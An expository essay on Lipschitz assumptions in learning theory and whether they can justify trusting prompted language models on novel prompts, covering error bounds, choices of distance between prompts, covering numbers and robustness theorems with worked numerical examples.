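# Lipschitz assumptions and the generalisation of prompted language models to novel inputs

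## The argument and the four things it needs

A Lipschitz assumption limits how fast a function can change, so that moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than a fixed multiple of that distance. Learning theorists use it to extend conclusions from inputs where they have checked a model to inputs where they haven't. If the model is right on one input, and neither its output nor the correct answer can change much over a short distance, then the model is nearly right on nearby inputs. Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to large language models given prompts unlike any text in their training data. The mathematics is sound and takes only a few lines, but whether it supports a conclusion about a real language model depends on quantities that somebody has to measure or bound.

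### Prompts, demonstrations and embeddings

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) defines a prompt as an input that guides a generative model's output. A prompted model is a trained model that a user steers only through the prompt, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). Many prompts contain demonstrations, which are worked examples with the answers filled in. For example, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), a study of how the small model Gemma-2-2b does addition, uses prompts that give "15 + 85 = 100" and "65 + 12 = 77" as demonstrations, then "43 + 90 =" for the model to complete.

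In-context learning is performing a task from demonstrations or instructions in the prompt, without further training. Schulhoff and colleagues warn that "learn" is misleading, because the skill may already have been in the training data and the prompt may only specify which skill the user wants. Two example sums, for instance, are unlikely to be enough to teach addition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the model did somewhat worse at arithmetic with one demonstration or none than with several, and suggests that this is because it has to adapt to the task "or at the very least" recognise it.

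Measuring the distance between prompts usually requires representing them as numbers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector of numbers called its embedding. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) stack the token vectors of an instruction into a matrix and pad shorter instructions with zeros, so that all instructions are points in the same space and a straight line can connect any two of them. Most points on such a line don't correspond to any text.

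The last term, "out-of-distribution input", means an input from a different source than the training or test examples. Most statistical guarantees in machine learning assume that there are no such inputs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines generalisation error as the average error over an endless stream of further examples from the same source as the training data. If the source changes, a low generalisation error does not guarantee low error on the new inputs. The Lipschitz argument is appealing partly because it is stated in terms of distances and does not refer to sources.

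### What Lipschitz continuity means

A metric space is a set together with a distance between its members. The distance is zero only between a member and itself, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality: going from a to c directly is never longer than going through b. Now take a function f from one metric space to another. It is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

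distance(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

where the left side uses the distance between outputs and the right side the distance between inputs. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. For a function on the number line, it caps the steepness of any straight line through two points of the graph.

The absolute value function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, despite its sharp corner at zero, because the absolute values of two inputs are never further apart than the inputs themselves. For example, −3 and 2 are 5 apart, and their absolute values are 1 apart. The square root has no Lipschitz constant on the numbers from 0 to 1. Between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, a hundred times the change in input. Between 0 and 0.000001 the factor is a thousand, and it keeps growing as the inputs approach zero. From 0.25 upwards, the square root has a local Lipschitz constant of 1, where "local"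 means that only a limited region counts. A step function that is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for all others also has no Lipschitz constant, because two inputs on either side of zero can be arbitrarily close and their outputs still differ by 1.

Unlike the points on a continuous line, prompts are finite in number if the vocabulary is finite and the length is capped, as Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) note in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*. Any function on a finite set of points with finite output distances has a Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of distinct points. It is therefore true that a language model is Lipschitz on prompts, but this means little without knowing how large the constant is.

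### From a known prompt to a new one

Let M be the model and T the target function, which maps each whole prompt (instruction, demonstrations and question together) to its correct answer. The error on a prompt z is the distance between M(z) and T(z). Let z′ be a prompt on which someone has already checked the model. The triangle inequality, with M(z′) as the stop along the way, gives

distance(M(z), T(z)) ≤ distance(M(z), M(z′)) + distance(M(z′), T(z)).

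A second use, on the last term and with T(z′) as the stop, gives

distance(M(z′), T(z)) ≤ distance(M(z′), T(z′)) + distance(T(z′), T(z)).

Putting the second line into the first leaves three terms. One is the change in the model's output between the two prompts, which is at most the model's constant times the distance from z to z′. Another is the change in the correct answer, at most the target's constant times the same distance. What remains is the known error on z′. Hence

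error(z) ≤ error(z′) + (model constant + target constant) × distance(z, z′).

Suppose errors run from 0 to 1, the known error is 0.02 and both constants are 1. For a new prompt at distance 0.05, the bound is 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.12, which is useful. At distance 0.6, it is 0.02 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.22. This bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out, because no error can exceed 1. The model could still be perfect at that distance, since a vacuous bound is not evidence of failure. With these constants, the bound becomes vacuous at a distance of 0.49. If both constants were 10, it would become vacuous at 0.049, so the bound for the prompt at 0.05 would be vacuous too.

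This argument is not new or specific to language models. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024), a study of image classifiers, adds the Lipschitz constants of the model and the target in the same way in one of its proofs. In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) consider the case where the model and target share one constant L, so the bound is 2L times the distance to the nearest training point plus an allowance for noise. They call this bound "trivial" and focus on tighter bounds for networks with a special structure. They still require that a worst-case error estimate, like this bound, grow as the input moves away from the training data.

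Even the simple version of the bound can be tightened. The inequality holds for every known prompt, so one can choose the prompt that gives the lowest bound, as *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) does for models that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. This need not be the nearest prompt. With both constants at 1, a known prompt at distance 0.05 with error 0.30 gives a bound of 0.40, while one at distance 0.10 with error 0.02 gives 0.22.

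Using the constant of the error itself, instead of the sum of the two constants, can tighten the bound more. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) does this for robots that plan with a learned model of their own motion. The error is the difference between model and target, and its constant is never larger than the sum. It can be far smaller because the two may rise and fall together. For example, a model that is always too high by 0.02 has an error that never changes, so the error's constant is zero. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, the largest training error is 0.1161, no point of the region lies more than 0.3633 from the training data, and the error's constant is 0.1919, so the error stays below 0.1859 everywhere in the region. Knuth and colleagues have to estimate the constant from further samples of the real system, so their guarantee holds only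 with the probability that the estimate is high enough. The same estimate for a language model would require fresh prompts with correct answers, which people who use this argument tend to lack.

### The four checks

Each part of the inequality is something that can go wrong.

1. There must be a distance under which the target changes slowly. The inequality is valid for any distance at all, but the constants depend on the choice, and rescaling is no way out, since halving every distance doubles both constants. If one counts changed digits, "43 + 90" is as close to "93 + 90" as to "44 + 90", yet the correct answer moves by 50 in one case and by 1 in the other.

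2. The known prompts must cover the region of use. Knuth and colleagues measure this by the dispersion, the distance from the worst-placed point of a region to its nearest training example. A single prompt needs only one good neighbour, whereas a claim about a whole region needs a neighbour for every prompt in it, and how many examples that takes depends heavily on the dimension of the space.

3. There must be an upper bound on the model's constant. Trying pairs of prompts and finding small changes doesn't supply one. Each pair shows that the constant is at least as large as the ratio for that pair, and some untried pair may be much steeper.

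4. The error on the known prompts must be low. It enters the bound at full size, and no amount of smoothness or coverage brings it down. It also has to be a real error, so a mistake in the answer key counts against the guarantee just as a mistake by the model does.

These conditions must all hold under the same distance. A small Lipschitz constant for the model in embedding space and a small one for the target in digit space do not together bound the model's error on a new input.

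### Why a smooth model proves nothing by itself

A model that answers "100" to every sum has a Lipschitz constant of zero, the lowest possible, because its output never changes. It is right on "15 + 85", so if that sum is the known prompt, the known error is zero and the inequality bounds the error on any other sum by the target's Lipschitz constant times the distance between the two sums. Only the target's smoothness can then limit the error over a given distance, and because the correct answers to sums vary, the model is wrong on almost all of them.

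Evidence about language models tends to concern the model's side. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026), a paper on choosing among a model's possible continuations, assumes that small changes to the context change the probabilities of the next token only slightly. It supports this assumption by observing that minor edits and paraphrases shift these probabilities only modestly. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but it bears only on the third check. The paper also concedes that its assumption may fail for discontinuous rewards, and marking a sum right or wrong gives a discontinuous reward.

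The older theory also depends on an assumption about the target that is easy to overlook. *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) calls a learning algorithm robust if the space of samples can be divided into finitely many cells so that any sample in the same cell as a training sample has nearly the same loss as that training sample. In short, a test sample similar to a training sample has a similar error. But in the paper's supervised setting, a sample is an input together with its correct answer, so two samples with similar inputs and very different answers do not count as similar. In its linear regression example, the gap between two losses is at most the difference between the correct answers plus a multiple of the difference between the inputs. Someone who applies this idea to a new prompt sees only the input, and must separately assume that the correct answers are close.

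An accurate model need not have a small Lipschitz constant either. A model that adds perfectly has the same constant as addition, which can be very large under a poorly chosen distance. The inequality then gives a poor bound even though the model makes no errors. A large constant therefore makes this argument fail, but it doesn't show whether the model is accurate.

### Three kinds of novelty

People call a prompt "novel" for at least three reasons. In the mildest case, the input is new but the task is familiar, as with a sum that was not in the training data. The GPT-3 paper tried to establish this kind of novelty by searching the training data for its three-digit test problems, in case the model was merely recalling answers.

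A new task differs from a new input. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) represents a task as a probability distribution over pairs of input and answer, and places a second distribution over the tasks themselves. A new input is then another draw from a task's distribution, while a new task is a draw from the distribution over tasks. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong and colleagues also distinguish a task absent from training from a familiar task under an unfamiliar instruction. For example, an Indian English speaker may use "revert" to mean "reply", but a model may know the word mainly from code, where it means "undo". In their analysis, demonstrations can provide enough evidence to outweigh one odd instruction, under conditions they spell out, but no number of demonstrations lets the model directly select a task that had zero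 probability in training. Success on such a task depends on breaking it into familiar pieces.

Inputs can also come from a new source, so that the task stays the same but the mix of questions changes, for example from two-digit sums in testing to nine-digit sums in an accounts office. Each prompt may still look ordinary on its own. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) isolates this case by changing the distribution of inputs while keeping the distribution of tasks and the noise fixed, and it assumes that all tasks share a Lipschitz constant.

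The inequality treats all three kinds of novelty only as distance. An unfamiliar sum, an unfamiliar task and a sum from an unfamiliar source receive the same bound if they lie equally far from a known prompt with the same error. This is convenient, but it makes the bound depend heavily on the choice of distance. In the prompt "2 # 2 = 4", "1 # 4 = 5", "3 # 5 =", the made-up symbol must mean addition, so the answer is 8. Changing one digit in the second demonstration, to "1 # 4 = 4", makes the symbol mean multiplication and the answer 15. A distance that places these two prompts close together gives the target a large Lipschitz constant, but one that places them far apart makes the first prompt of little use in bounding the error on the second.

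## Choosing a distance between prompts

For a distance between prompts to be useful, the correct answer must change slowly as the distance grows, and new prompts must still lie close to known ones. It is easy to meet the first condition alone by putting all prompts far apart, or the second alone by putting them all close together.

For sums, one distance clearly meets the first demand: the total change in the numerical values of the terms. If a becomes a′ and b becomes b′, then

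|(a + b) − (a′ + b′)| ≤ |a − a′| + |b − b′|

so the target has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Anyone can compute this distance without knowing either sum. But it works only for prompts that contain two numbers and ask for their total, and somebody has to know that beforehand. It can also be wasteful. "999998 + 1" and "1 + 999998" are 1,999,994 apart, though they have the same answer. The usual candidates for a more general distance are the number of edits, the distance between input embeddings, the distance between hidden representations and the distance between tasks.

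### Counting edits

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the usual Lipschitz constant is defined for vectors of real numbers, so it does not directly apply to text. It suggests using the Levenshtein distance instead, which is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The distance can also be counted in tokens.

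Addition behaves badly under this distance. The table compares four new sums with the known prompt "999998 + 1 =", whose answer is 999999.

| New sum | Answer | Edits to the prompt | Change in value of the terms | Change in value of the answer | Edits to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999997 + 1 | 999998 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 999999 + 1 | 1000000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 199998 + 1 | 199999 | 1 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 1 |
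| 1000000 + 1 | 1000001 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

When two six-digit numbers are added, changing the leading digit of one can change the sum by up to 800,000. A model that adds perfectly has the same Lipschitz constant as the target, so the central inequality allows an error of up to 1,600,000 after one changed digit. After two, the bound is 3,200,000, which is vacuous because the sums lie between 200,000 and 1,999,998 and can differ by at most 1,799,998.

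The distance between answers also matters. Going from 999998 + 1 to 999999 + 1 changes one term by 1, but it changes every digit of the answer and adds another. With longer rows of nines, the number of edits keeps growing. So if inputs are compared by value and answers by digit edits, no single Lipschitz constant holds for addition on terms of every length. Marking answers only as right or wrong is worse still. Any two different answers are then 1 apart, and the target's constant is 1. Since two different sums are also at least 1 apart in value, the bound is vacuous for every new sum.

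When a language model gets a sum wrong, its answer tends to have most digits right but be far from the correct value. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, 5,000 sums of seven terms each. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight terms, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. In their example, the correct sum is 833, and models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. Newer models may err differently, but these results are a reason not to assume that an answer with nearly all its digits right is close in value.

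Counting tokens rather than characters makes the distance depend on the model. Levy and Geva note that Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B has one token per digit. Changing 121 to 999 is therefore one edit in Llama 3 and three in Mistral 7B.

In ordinary language, counting word edits can place a prompt with the opposite answer closer to the original than a paraphrase, often because of a single word. If a prompt contains "The refund is payable" and asks whether the clerk should pay, inserting "not" before "payable" is one edit and reverses the correct answer. Rewriting the sentence as "The customer is owed the money back" takes many edits and leaves the answer unchanged.

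Edit distance makes sense for some tasks. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds how much one character edit can change the gap between a classifier's score for the correct label and its score for a rival. If the gap is 2.5 and an edit changes it by at most 1, no two edits can make the rival win. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the method certified the correct label for 38.80% of texts against any single edit, and for 13.93% against any two.

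Their definition of a certified text assumes that the permitted edits never change the correct label. That is reasonable for news topics, since a typo rarely turns a sports report into a business report, but it is false for sums, where changing one digit can change the answer. Even their classifiers, which were trained to be smooth under this distance, have few guarantees left after two character edits, and a new prompt usually differs from every known prompt by far more than that.

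### Distance between input embeddings

Embeddings are meant to place words with similar meanings close together, so replacing a word in a prompt with a synonym should move the prompt only a short distance, even if the two words are spelled differently. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) gives "enormous" and "big" as an example of words that should lead to similar continuations. Two widely used sets of embeddings, Word2Vec and GloVe, derive from counts of which words occur in which contexts. But opposites can also occur in the same contexts, so prompts that are close by this measure may have different answers.

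Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* that no single distance on text can be meaningful for every task. Their example is the pair "I am happy" and "I am sad", which have the same correct answer if the task is to identify sentence structure but opposite answers if the task is to identify sentiment.

Combining word vectors into a single distance between whole prompts brings further problems. Stacking the vectors in rows, as Tong and colleagues do for instructions, makes the distance sensitive to word position. Adding "please" at the start of a prompt moves every later word down a row, so the new prompt can be far from the original even though both have the same answer.

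Averaging the vectors, as one version of Word2Vec does, avoids this but makes negation almost disappear in a long prompt. If a prompt has n words with average vector m, adding a word with vector e moves the average by

(e − m) / (n + 1).

Adding "not" to a 9-word prompt moves the average embedding by a tenth of the gap between e, the embedding of "not", and m, the average before the addition, while adding it to a 999-word prompt moves the average by a thousandth of the gap. The answer flips in both cases, so the target's Lipschitz constant has to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the prompt.

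Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a compromise distance between the layers of their classifiers. It works like the edit distance, but replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them, and inserting or deleting a vector adds that vector's length. Inserting "please" no longer affects how the later words are compared, and inserting "not" adds the same amount in a long prompt as in a short one. However, the amount added by inserting a word still doesn't depend on how the word changes the answer.

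### Distance between hidden representations

A language model's hidden representations are the vectors it computes from its input embeddings, layer by layer. In later layers, the vector at the last token can reflect the whole prompt, so distances between these vectors might place "payable" far from "not payable" and the rewording close to the original. Whether they do depends on what the model has learned. If it has not learned to represent the negation, the two opposite prompts may be close together, and the target then has a large Lipschitz constant under this distance for the same prompts that the model gets wrong.

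There is some evidence about what the representations of numbers contain. Levy and Geva trained probes, small functions that read a quantity off a hidden vector, on the numbers up to 2,000. Probes trained to read the whole value succeeded in fewer than 1% of cases. Probes that read each digit as one of ten positions around a circle recovered all the digits 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B.

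On such a circle 9 is next to 0, so changing a first digit from 1 to 9 moves it two steps, a distance of 1.18 if the radius is 1. Changing it from 1 to 6 moves it to the opposite side, a distance of 2. In the plane that the probe reads, 199 is therefore closer to 999 than to 699, although it differs from 999 by 800 and from 699 by only 500. Llama seems to use these circles. When the researchers moved a digit's representation halfway round, the model's output changed to exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, against 0.1% for a random replacement. They don't rule out other representations of the same number elsewhere in the vector, so distance between full hidden vectors may match differences in value better than distance in this plane does.

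The choice of layer is also open. Sun and colleagues trained three language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and penalised them when their loss (a measure of how wrong an output is) changed quickly relative to hidden distance. They then altered the text to try to make the models fail. Under this attack, the BERT model got 68.2% right when the penalty applied mostly to early layers, compared with 74.1% and 75.1% in the two other settings. Sun and colleagues suggest that early-layer distances resemble edit distances, which have little to do with the correct label. This is plausible, but the gaps were smaller for the other two models, at most 2.9 percentage points for GPT-2 and 1.2 for T5.

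### Distance between tasks

If the novelty lies in the task, one can try to measure how far apart the tasks are. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, often describe each task in a family by a set of numbers called its "context". Sabbioni, Corda and Restelli (2023), in *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, use a minigolf simulation whose context is the length of the putter and the friction of the green. They assume that when contexts are similar, rewards and the effects of each action are similar too, and call this reasonable for real-world problems. From this they prove that the expected total reward of a fixed, sufficiently smooth way of acting differs between two tasks by at most a constant times the distance between their contexts.

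This is believable for friction. But even in minigolf the reward isn't Lipschitz in the stroke, because holing the ball earns 0, falling short earns −1 and overshooting earns −100, so hitting the ball very slightly harder can lower the reward by 100. The method still performed well there, but the guarantee didn't apply.

Language tasks rarely have a numerical parameter, such as a friction coefficient, that can be used to measure the distance between them. The prompts "Add the numbers" and "Multiply the numbers" differ by one word. For 2 and 2 they have the same answer, for 3 and 5 the answers are 8 and 15, and for two six-digit numbers the answers can differ by almost a trillion. A distance based on comparing answers therefore depends on which inputs are chosen, and computing it requires the correct answers to both tasks.

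### Two ways to make the assumption empty

A Lipschitz assumption becomes circular if the distance between prompts is built from the answers. In *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning*, Sodhani, Meier and colleagues (2021) call a family of tasks Lipschitz if rewards and dynamics change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between contexts. They say this is "not a limiting assumption", because they don't presuppose access to the contexts and so can choose them to make the condition hold. They then define the distance between two tasks as the largest difference in their rewards and dynamics over all situations and actions, which makes the rewards and dynamics Lipschitz by definition.

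The same trick works for prompts if we define the distance between two prompts as the difference between their correct answers. Every target then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, even one that assigns a random number to each prompt. (A proper metric also needs a small fixed amount added between different prompts, because "43 + 90" and "44 + 89" would otherwise be at distance zero.) But to measure how far a new prompt is from a known one, you need the new prompt's correct answer, and with that answer you could check the model directly.

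Sodhani and colleagues avoid the circularity because their agent can act in the new environment and infer the context from the rewards and transitions it observes. In a simulation of a running cheetah whose torso length varied, distances between the inferred contexts had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the true distances, compared with 0.23 when the researchers left out the part of the training meant to make the two correspond. Even so, they state that their guarantees cover only tasks close to the training tasks. Someone with an unanswered prompt has no rewards to observe, so the remark that one can always choose suitable contexts doesn't help them.

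The finite number of prompts, which gives every function on them a Lipschitz constant, empties the assumption in another way. The constant is at most D/s, where D is the range of the outputs and s is the smallest distance between two different prompts. Now put that constant into the central inequality. Any new prompt is at least s away from any known one, so the term for the target is allowed to reach

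(D/s) × s = D

or more. That is the whole range of possible errors, so the bound is vacuous for every new prompt. Finiteness alone is never a reason to trust a model on an input that nobody has checked.

An extreme case of this is to set the distance between any two different inputs to 1. Sun and colleagues use this distance in a proof, but call such choices degenerate and unreasonable in practice because they make each input an isolated point and robustness trivial.

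The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general objection in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). He argued that calling two things similar is uninformative until one specifies in what respect, because any two things are alike in some respects and different in others. Once one has specified the respect, the word "similar" adds little. Applied to prompts, "similar prompts have similar answers" is empty if the respect is left open, and circular if the respect is having similar answers. To avoid both problems, one needs a respect that one can check without the answer and has a separate reason to connect with the answer. Numerical value is such a respect for addition, because of the inequality at the start of this section, but the prompt about the refund has no comparable rule.

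### Knowledge continuity

Sun and colleagues respond to the lack of a natural distance on text by using the distances inside the model. Their condition, knowledge continuity, concerns how fast the model's loss changes with hidden distance. Take an example x with correct answer y, and draw another example x′ with correct answer y′ from the same data, such that the model's outputs on the two differ. Then compute

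|loss on (x, y) − loss on (x′, y′)| / hidden distance between x and x′.

The volatility of the first example is the average of this ratio over all such draws. The model is ε-knowledge continuous at that layer if the average volatility over all examples is below ε.

This resembles the Lipschitz constant of the error that Knuth and colleagues estimate for robots, but it uses the average ratio instead of the largest. It therefore allows steep changes if they are rare in the data.

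The theorem that follows is about probabilities. Choose a reference set of examples, and call an example atypical if its loss differs by more than η, on average, from that of a randomly drawn example. In the simplest limiting form of the result, an example whose hidden representation lies within δ of the reference set is atypical with probability at most

εδ/η.

With ε = 0.2 and η = 0.5, the probability is at most 0.04 at a distance of 0.1. The bound reaches 1 at a distance of 2.5, where it becomes uninformative. The full version of the bound also divides by a factor that depends on how probable the reference set is and how large hidden distances can get.

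This avoids the circularity, because anyone with access to the model can compute the hidden distance from a new prompt to the known ones without knowing the new prompt's answer. It also uses evidence about the target, since the losses come from examples with correct answers. The quantity seems to have some practical relevance, since average volatility explained 35% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded across the language models tested on film reviews.

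The guarantee still does not prove that the new answer is correct. Its probability is over examples from the same distribution as the data, so it does not cover a prompt from a new source. Sun and colleagues say explicitly that it does not protect large language models against out-of-distribution attacks. The condition also concerns how stable the loss is, not how large, so a model that is equally wrong on every example has a volatility of zero, the best possible.

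### The Lipschitz-logit condition

Balasundaram and colleagues make a narrower assumption, about the last step of producing a word. A language model condenses the text so far into one vector, the context embedding, and uses it to compute a score, or logit, for each word in the vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The Lipschitz-logit condition holds if each word's logit changes by at most L times the change in the context embedding, apart from a deviation of at most ε in each logit.

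The consequence takes a few lines to derive. If two context embeddings are a distance d apart, each score differs by at most Ld + 2ε. The logarithm of the total differs by no more than that either. The logarithm of any word's probability therefore changes by at most

2Ld + 4ε.

The same bound holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, because it is an average of these differences in log probability. In transformers, which underlie today's large language models, the score is the dot product of the context embedding and the word's embedding, so L is the length of the longest word embedding.

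Suppose L is 5 and ε is zero. At a distance of 0.01, no word's probability changes by more than a factor of about 1.11. At a distance of 1, the bound allows a factor of over 22,000, so it rules out very little.

In the negation example, suppose the model is right about the refund both times, giving "yes" a probability of 0.9 without the "not" and 0.1 with it. These probabilities differ by a factor of 9, so the two context embeddings must be at least 0.22 apart. The condition links this distance to the model's own predictions, so a model that ignores "not" also satisfies it. The condition starts from the context embedding, so bounding how much the embedding changes from one text to another requires a separate result. Balasundaram and colleagues give such a bound for transformers when the size of the inputs is limited.

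They also apply the condition to the process that generates natural text, where it is an assumption about the world. Their experiments support this assumption only for very short contexts. They predicted each word of a set of Wikipedia articles from the single word before it, and borrowed statistics from up to 50 words with nearby embeddings. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, from about 700 to 520 for a crude counting method and from about 310 to 295 for a stronger one. So nearby embeddings carry information about the next word, though the gain was small for the stronger method.

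Even a perfect version of this result would be about which word people are likely to write next. That word is often the correct answer after "43 + 90 =", but it may not be after a question that people commonly get wrong.

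## Checking that known examples lie close enough

Once someone has chosen a distance, they can check coverage by working out how many known prompts they need for every prompt in the region of use to have one nearby. In the standard definitions, which Xu and Mannor use, a set of points is an r-cover of a region if every member of the region lies within r of some point in the set. The covering number is the size of the smallest such set.

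### How many known points a region needs

The central inequality determines how close the known examples must be. Suppose the model makes no errors on the known examples, and the Lipschitz constants of the model and the target add up to C. To guarantee an error of at most t, every prompt must lie within a radius r = t/C of a known example. For example, if C is 1 and t is 0.1, then r is 0.1.

Now suppose the inputs fill a unit cube in d dimensions, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The points within 0.1 of a known point then form a small cube with sides of 0.2. In one dimension, five known points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover the line from 0 to 1. In d dimensions, a grid with those five values on every axis covers the unit cube with 5^d points. No smaller set can cover it, because each small cube has a volume of 0.2^d and it takes 5^d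 of them to make up a volume of 1.

| Combined constant | Radius | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 25 | about 9.8 million | about 8 × 10^69 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 100 | 10 billion | 10^100 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 2,500 | about 10^17 | about 8 × 10^169 |

In today's language models, a token's embedding usually has thousands of coordinates, and stacking the embeddings of a prompt's tokens multiplies that number by the prompt's length.

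These counts also assume that someone can choose where the known points go. If the points arrive at random, it takes about 95 on average to get at least one in each of the 25 cells in two dimensions, and about 163 million to cover every cell in ten dimensions. Even then, another point can be 0.2 away from the known point in its cell instead of 0.1, which doubles the error that the bound allows.

Addition under the value distance has only two dimensions, so covering it with known examples is feasible if approximate answers are acceptable. If the terms range from 0 to 999,999 and the model and the target each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 1,000 requires a known sum within 500 of each sum. A grid of four million known sums is enough. Guaranteeing an exact answer requires an error below 1, so the known sum must be less than 0.5 away. No two sums are that close,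 so all trillion possible sums would have to be checked.

### The best possible rate

The covering number concerns the worst-placed prompt, and one might hope that the average error is less demanding. The statistician Charles Stone settled this in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982). In the case that matters here, a learner sees n examples with noisy answers and knows only that the target is Lipschitz, with some limit on its constant. Even with the best possible method, the average squared error on the hardest such target shrinks no faster than in proportion to

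n^(−2/(2+d)).

At d = 10, the exponent is −1/6, so halving the squared error takes 2^6 = 64 times as many examples, and cutting it to a tenth takes a million times as many. In two dimensions, the corresponding factors are 4 and 100. In 100 dimensions, halving the squared error takes 2^51 (more than two quadrillion) times as many examples.

Noise accounts for only part of this. Even if every answer is exact, n well-placed points leave gaps proportional in size to n^(−1/d), so the squared error falls like n^(−2/d). At d = 10, halving the squared error takes 32 times as many examples.

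Stone's result is about the hardest Lipschitz target, and particular targets can be far easier. Someone who knows that the answer is a fixed weighted sum of the two terms can work out both weights from "1 + 0 = 1" and "0 + 1 = 1", and then get every other sum right, however far it is from those examples. So if a model adds correctly far from all its examples, it must be relying on some structure beyond smoothness. We can't use the Lipschitz argument to explain that success or predict how far it extends.

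### Low intrinsic dimension

The usual reply is that real data occupy only a small part of the space, so the number of coordinates overstates the problem. For example, a thread winding through a 100-dimensional cube is still one-dimensional. If it is 3 units long, 15 evenly spaced points are enough to put every part of it within 0.1 of a point. The number of dimensions needed to describe the data within the space is called their intrinsic dimension. With methods such as averaging over nearest neighbours, the rate at which error falls as examples are added can depend on this number instead of on d.

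This may be true of prompts, but a guarantee would require showing that the dimension is low under the same distance that gives the model and the target small constants, and at the radius the guarantee needs. Any finite set of texts has dimension zero at a small enough radius, because every text is then an isolated point, but this doesn't tell us how many known prompts are needed at a radius of 0.1. The size of the set also matters, because covering a long enough curve takes as many points as covering a cube.

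The hardest thing to show is that new prompts lie on the same low-dimensional set as the old ones, because a sample of old prompts is evidence only of where old prompts lie. Sums written as "a + b =" form a two-parameter family, but if a user spells out the numbers or puts a misleading sentence in front, the prompt is outside that family. If a new prompt lies a distance h off the set, its nearest known prompt may be as far away as r + h, and the error bound rises by up to C × h. For prompts that people call novel, h may well be larger than r.

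### Xu and Mannor's theorem

Xu and Mannor's theorem concerns the average loss over many test samples, so it doesn't require a known example near every prompt. It can tolerate gaps where samples rarely fall.

In their robustness condition, let K be the number of cells and ε the most by which a sample's loss can differ from that of a training sample in the same cell. Let M be the largest possible loss and n the number of training samples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

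|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M × √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The proof bounds two sources of error. The first comes from replacing each test sample with training samples from its own cell, which changes the loss by at most ε. The second comes from the mismatch between the share of training samples in each cell and the cell's true probability. Summed over all cells, this mismatch is at most the square root with probability 1 − δ, and it changes the loss by at most M times its size.

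The theorem applies directly to a Lipschitz loss. If the loss changes by at most c times the distance between samples, we can pick any γ, use cells no more than γ across and set ε = cγ. The number of cells is then the covering number at radius γ/2. Suppose the samples fill a unit square (one coordinate for the input, one for the answer), c and M are 1, δ is 0.05 and there are 10,000 samples. With γ = 0.2 there are 25 cells, and the bound on the gap is 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26. Shrinking the cells to γ = 0.02 gives 2,500 of them and raises the bound to 0.02 + 0.59 = 0.61. In ten dimensions with γ = 0.2, the bound is vacuous until there are about 21 million samples, and reducing the square-root term to 0.1 takes 1.35 billion.

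When a task has discrete answers, each answer needs its own cells. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives the number of cells as the number of possible answers times the covering number of the inputs. Adding two numbers up to 999,999 has almost two million possible answers, although most pairings of an answer with a region of inputs never occur.

The theorem also allows the loss to change sharply in some places. If the condition fails for 5% of the training samples, the bound grows by at most 0.05 × M. This helps with language, where a word like "not" can make the loss jump.

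*Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) observes that bounds of this type are generally not tight, because the covering numbers can be large. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) weakens the dependence on K by using the data to estimate how far the fraction of examples in each cell differs from the cell's probability. This can make the bound much tighter in practice, but the theorem still relies on the same main assumption.

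The proof assumes that the training and test samples are independent draws from the same source, and its second half depends entirely on this assumption. If the training source never produces refund prompts containing "not", the cells for those prompts have probability zero and add nothing to the expected loss. Half the prompts from a new source might fall in those cells. The theorem would still hold for the training source, but it would not apply to the new one.

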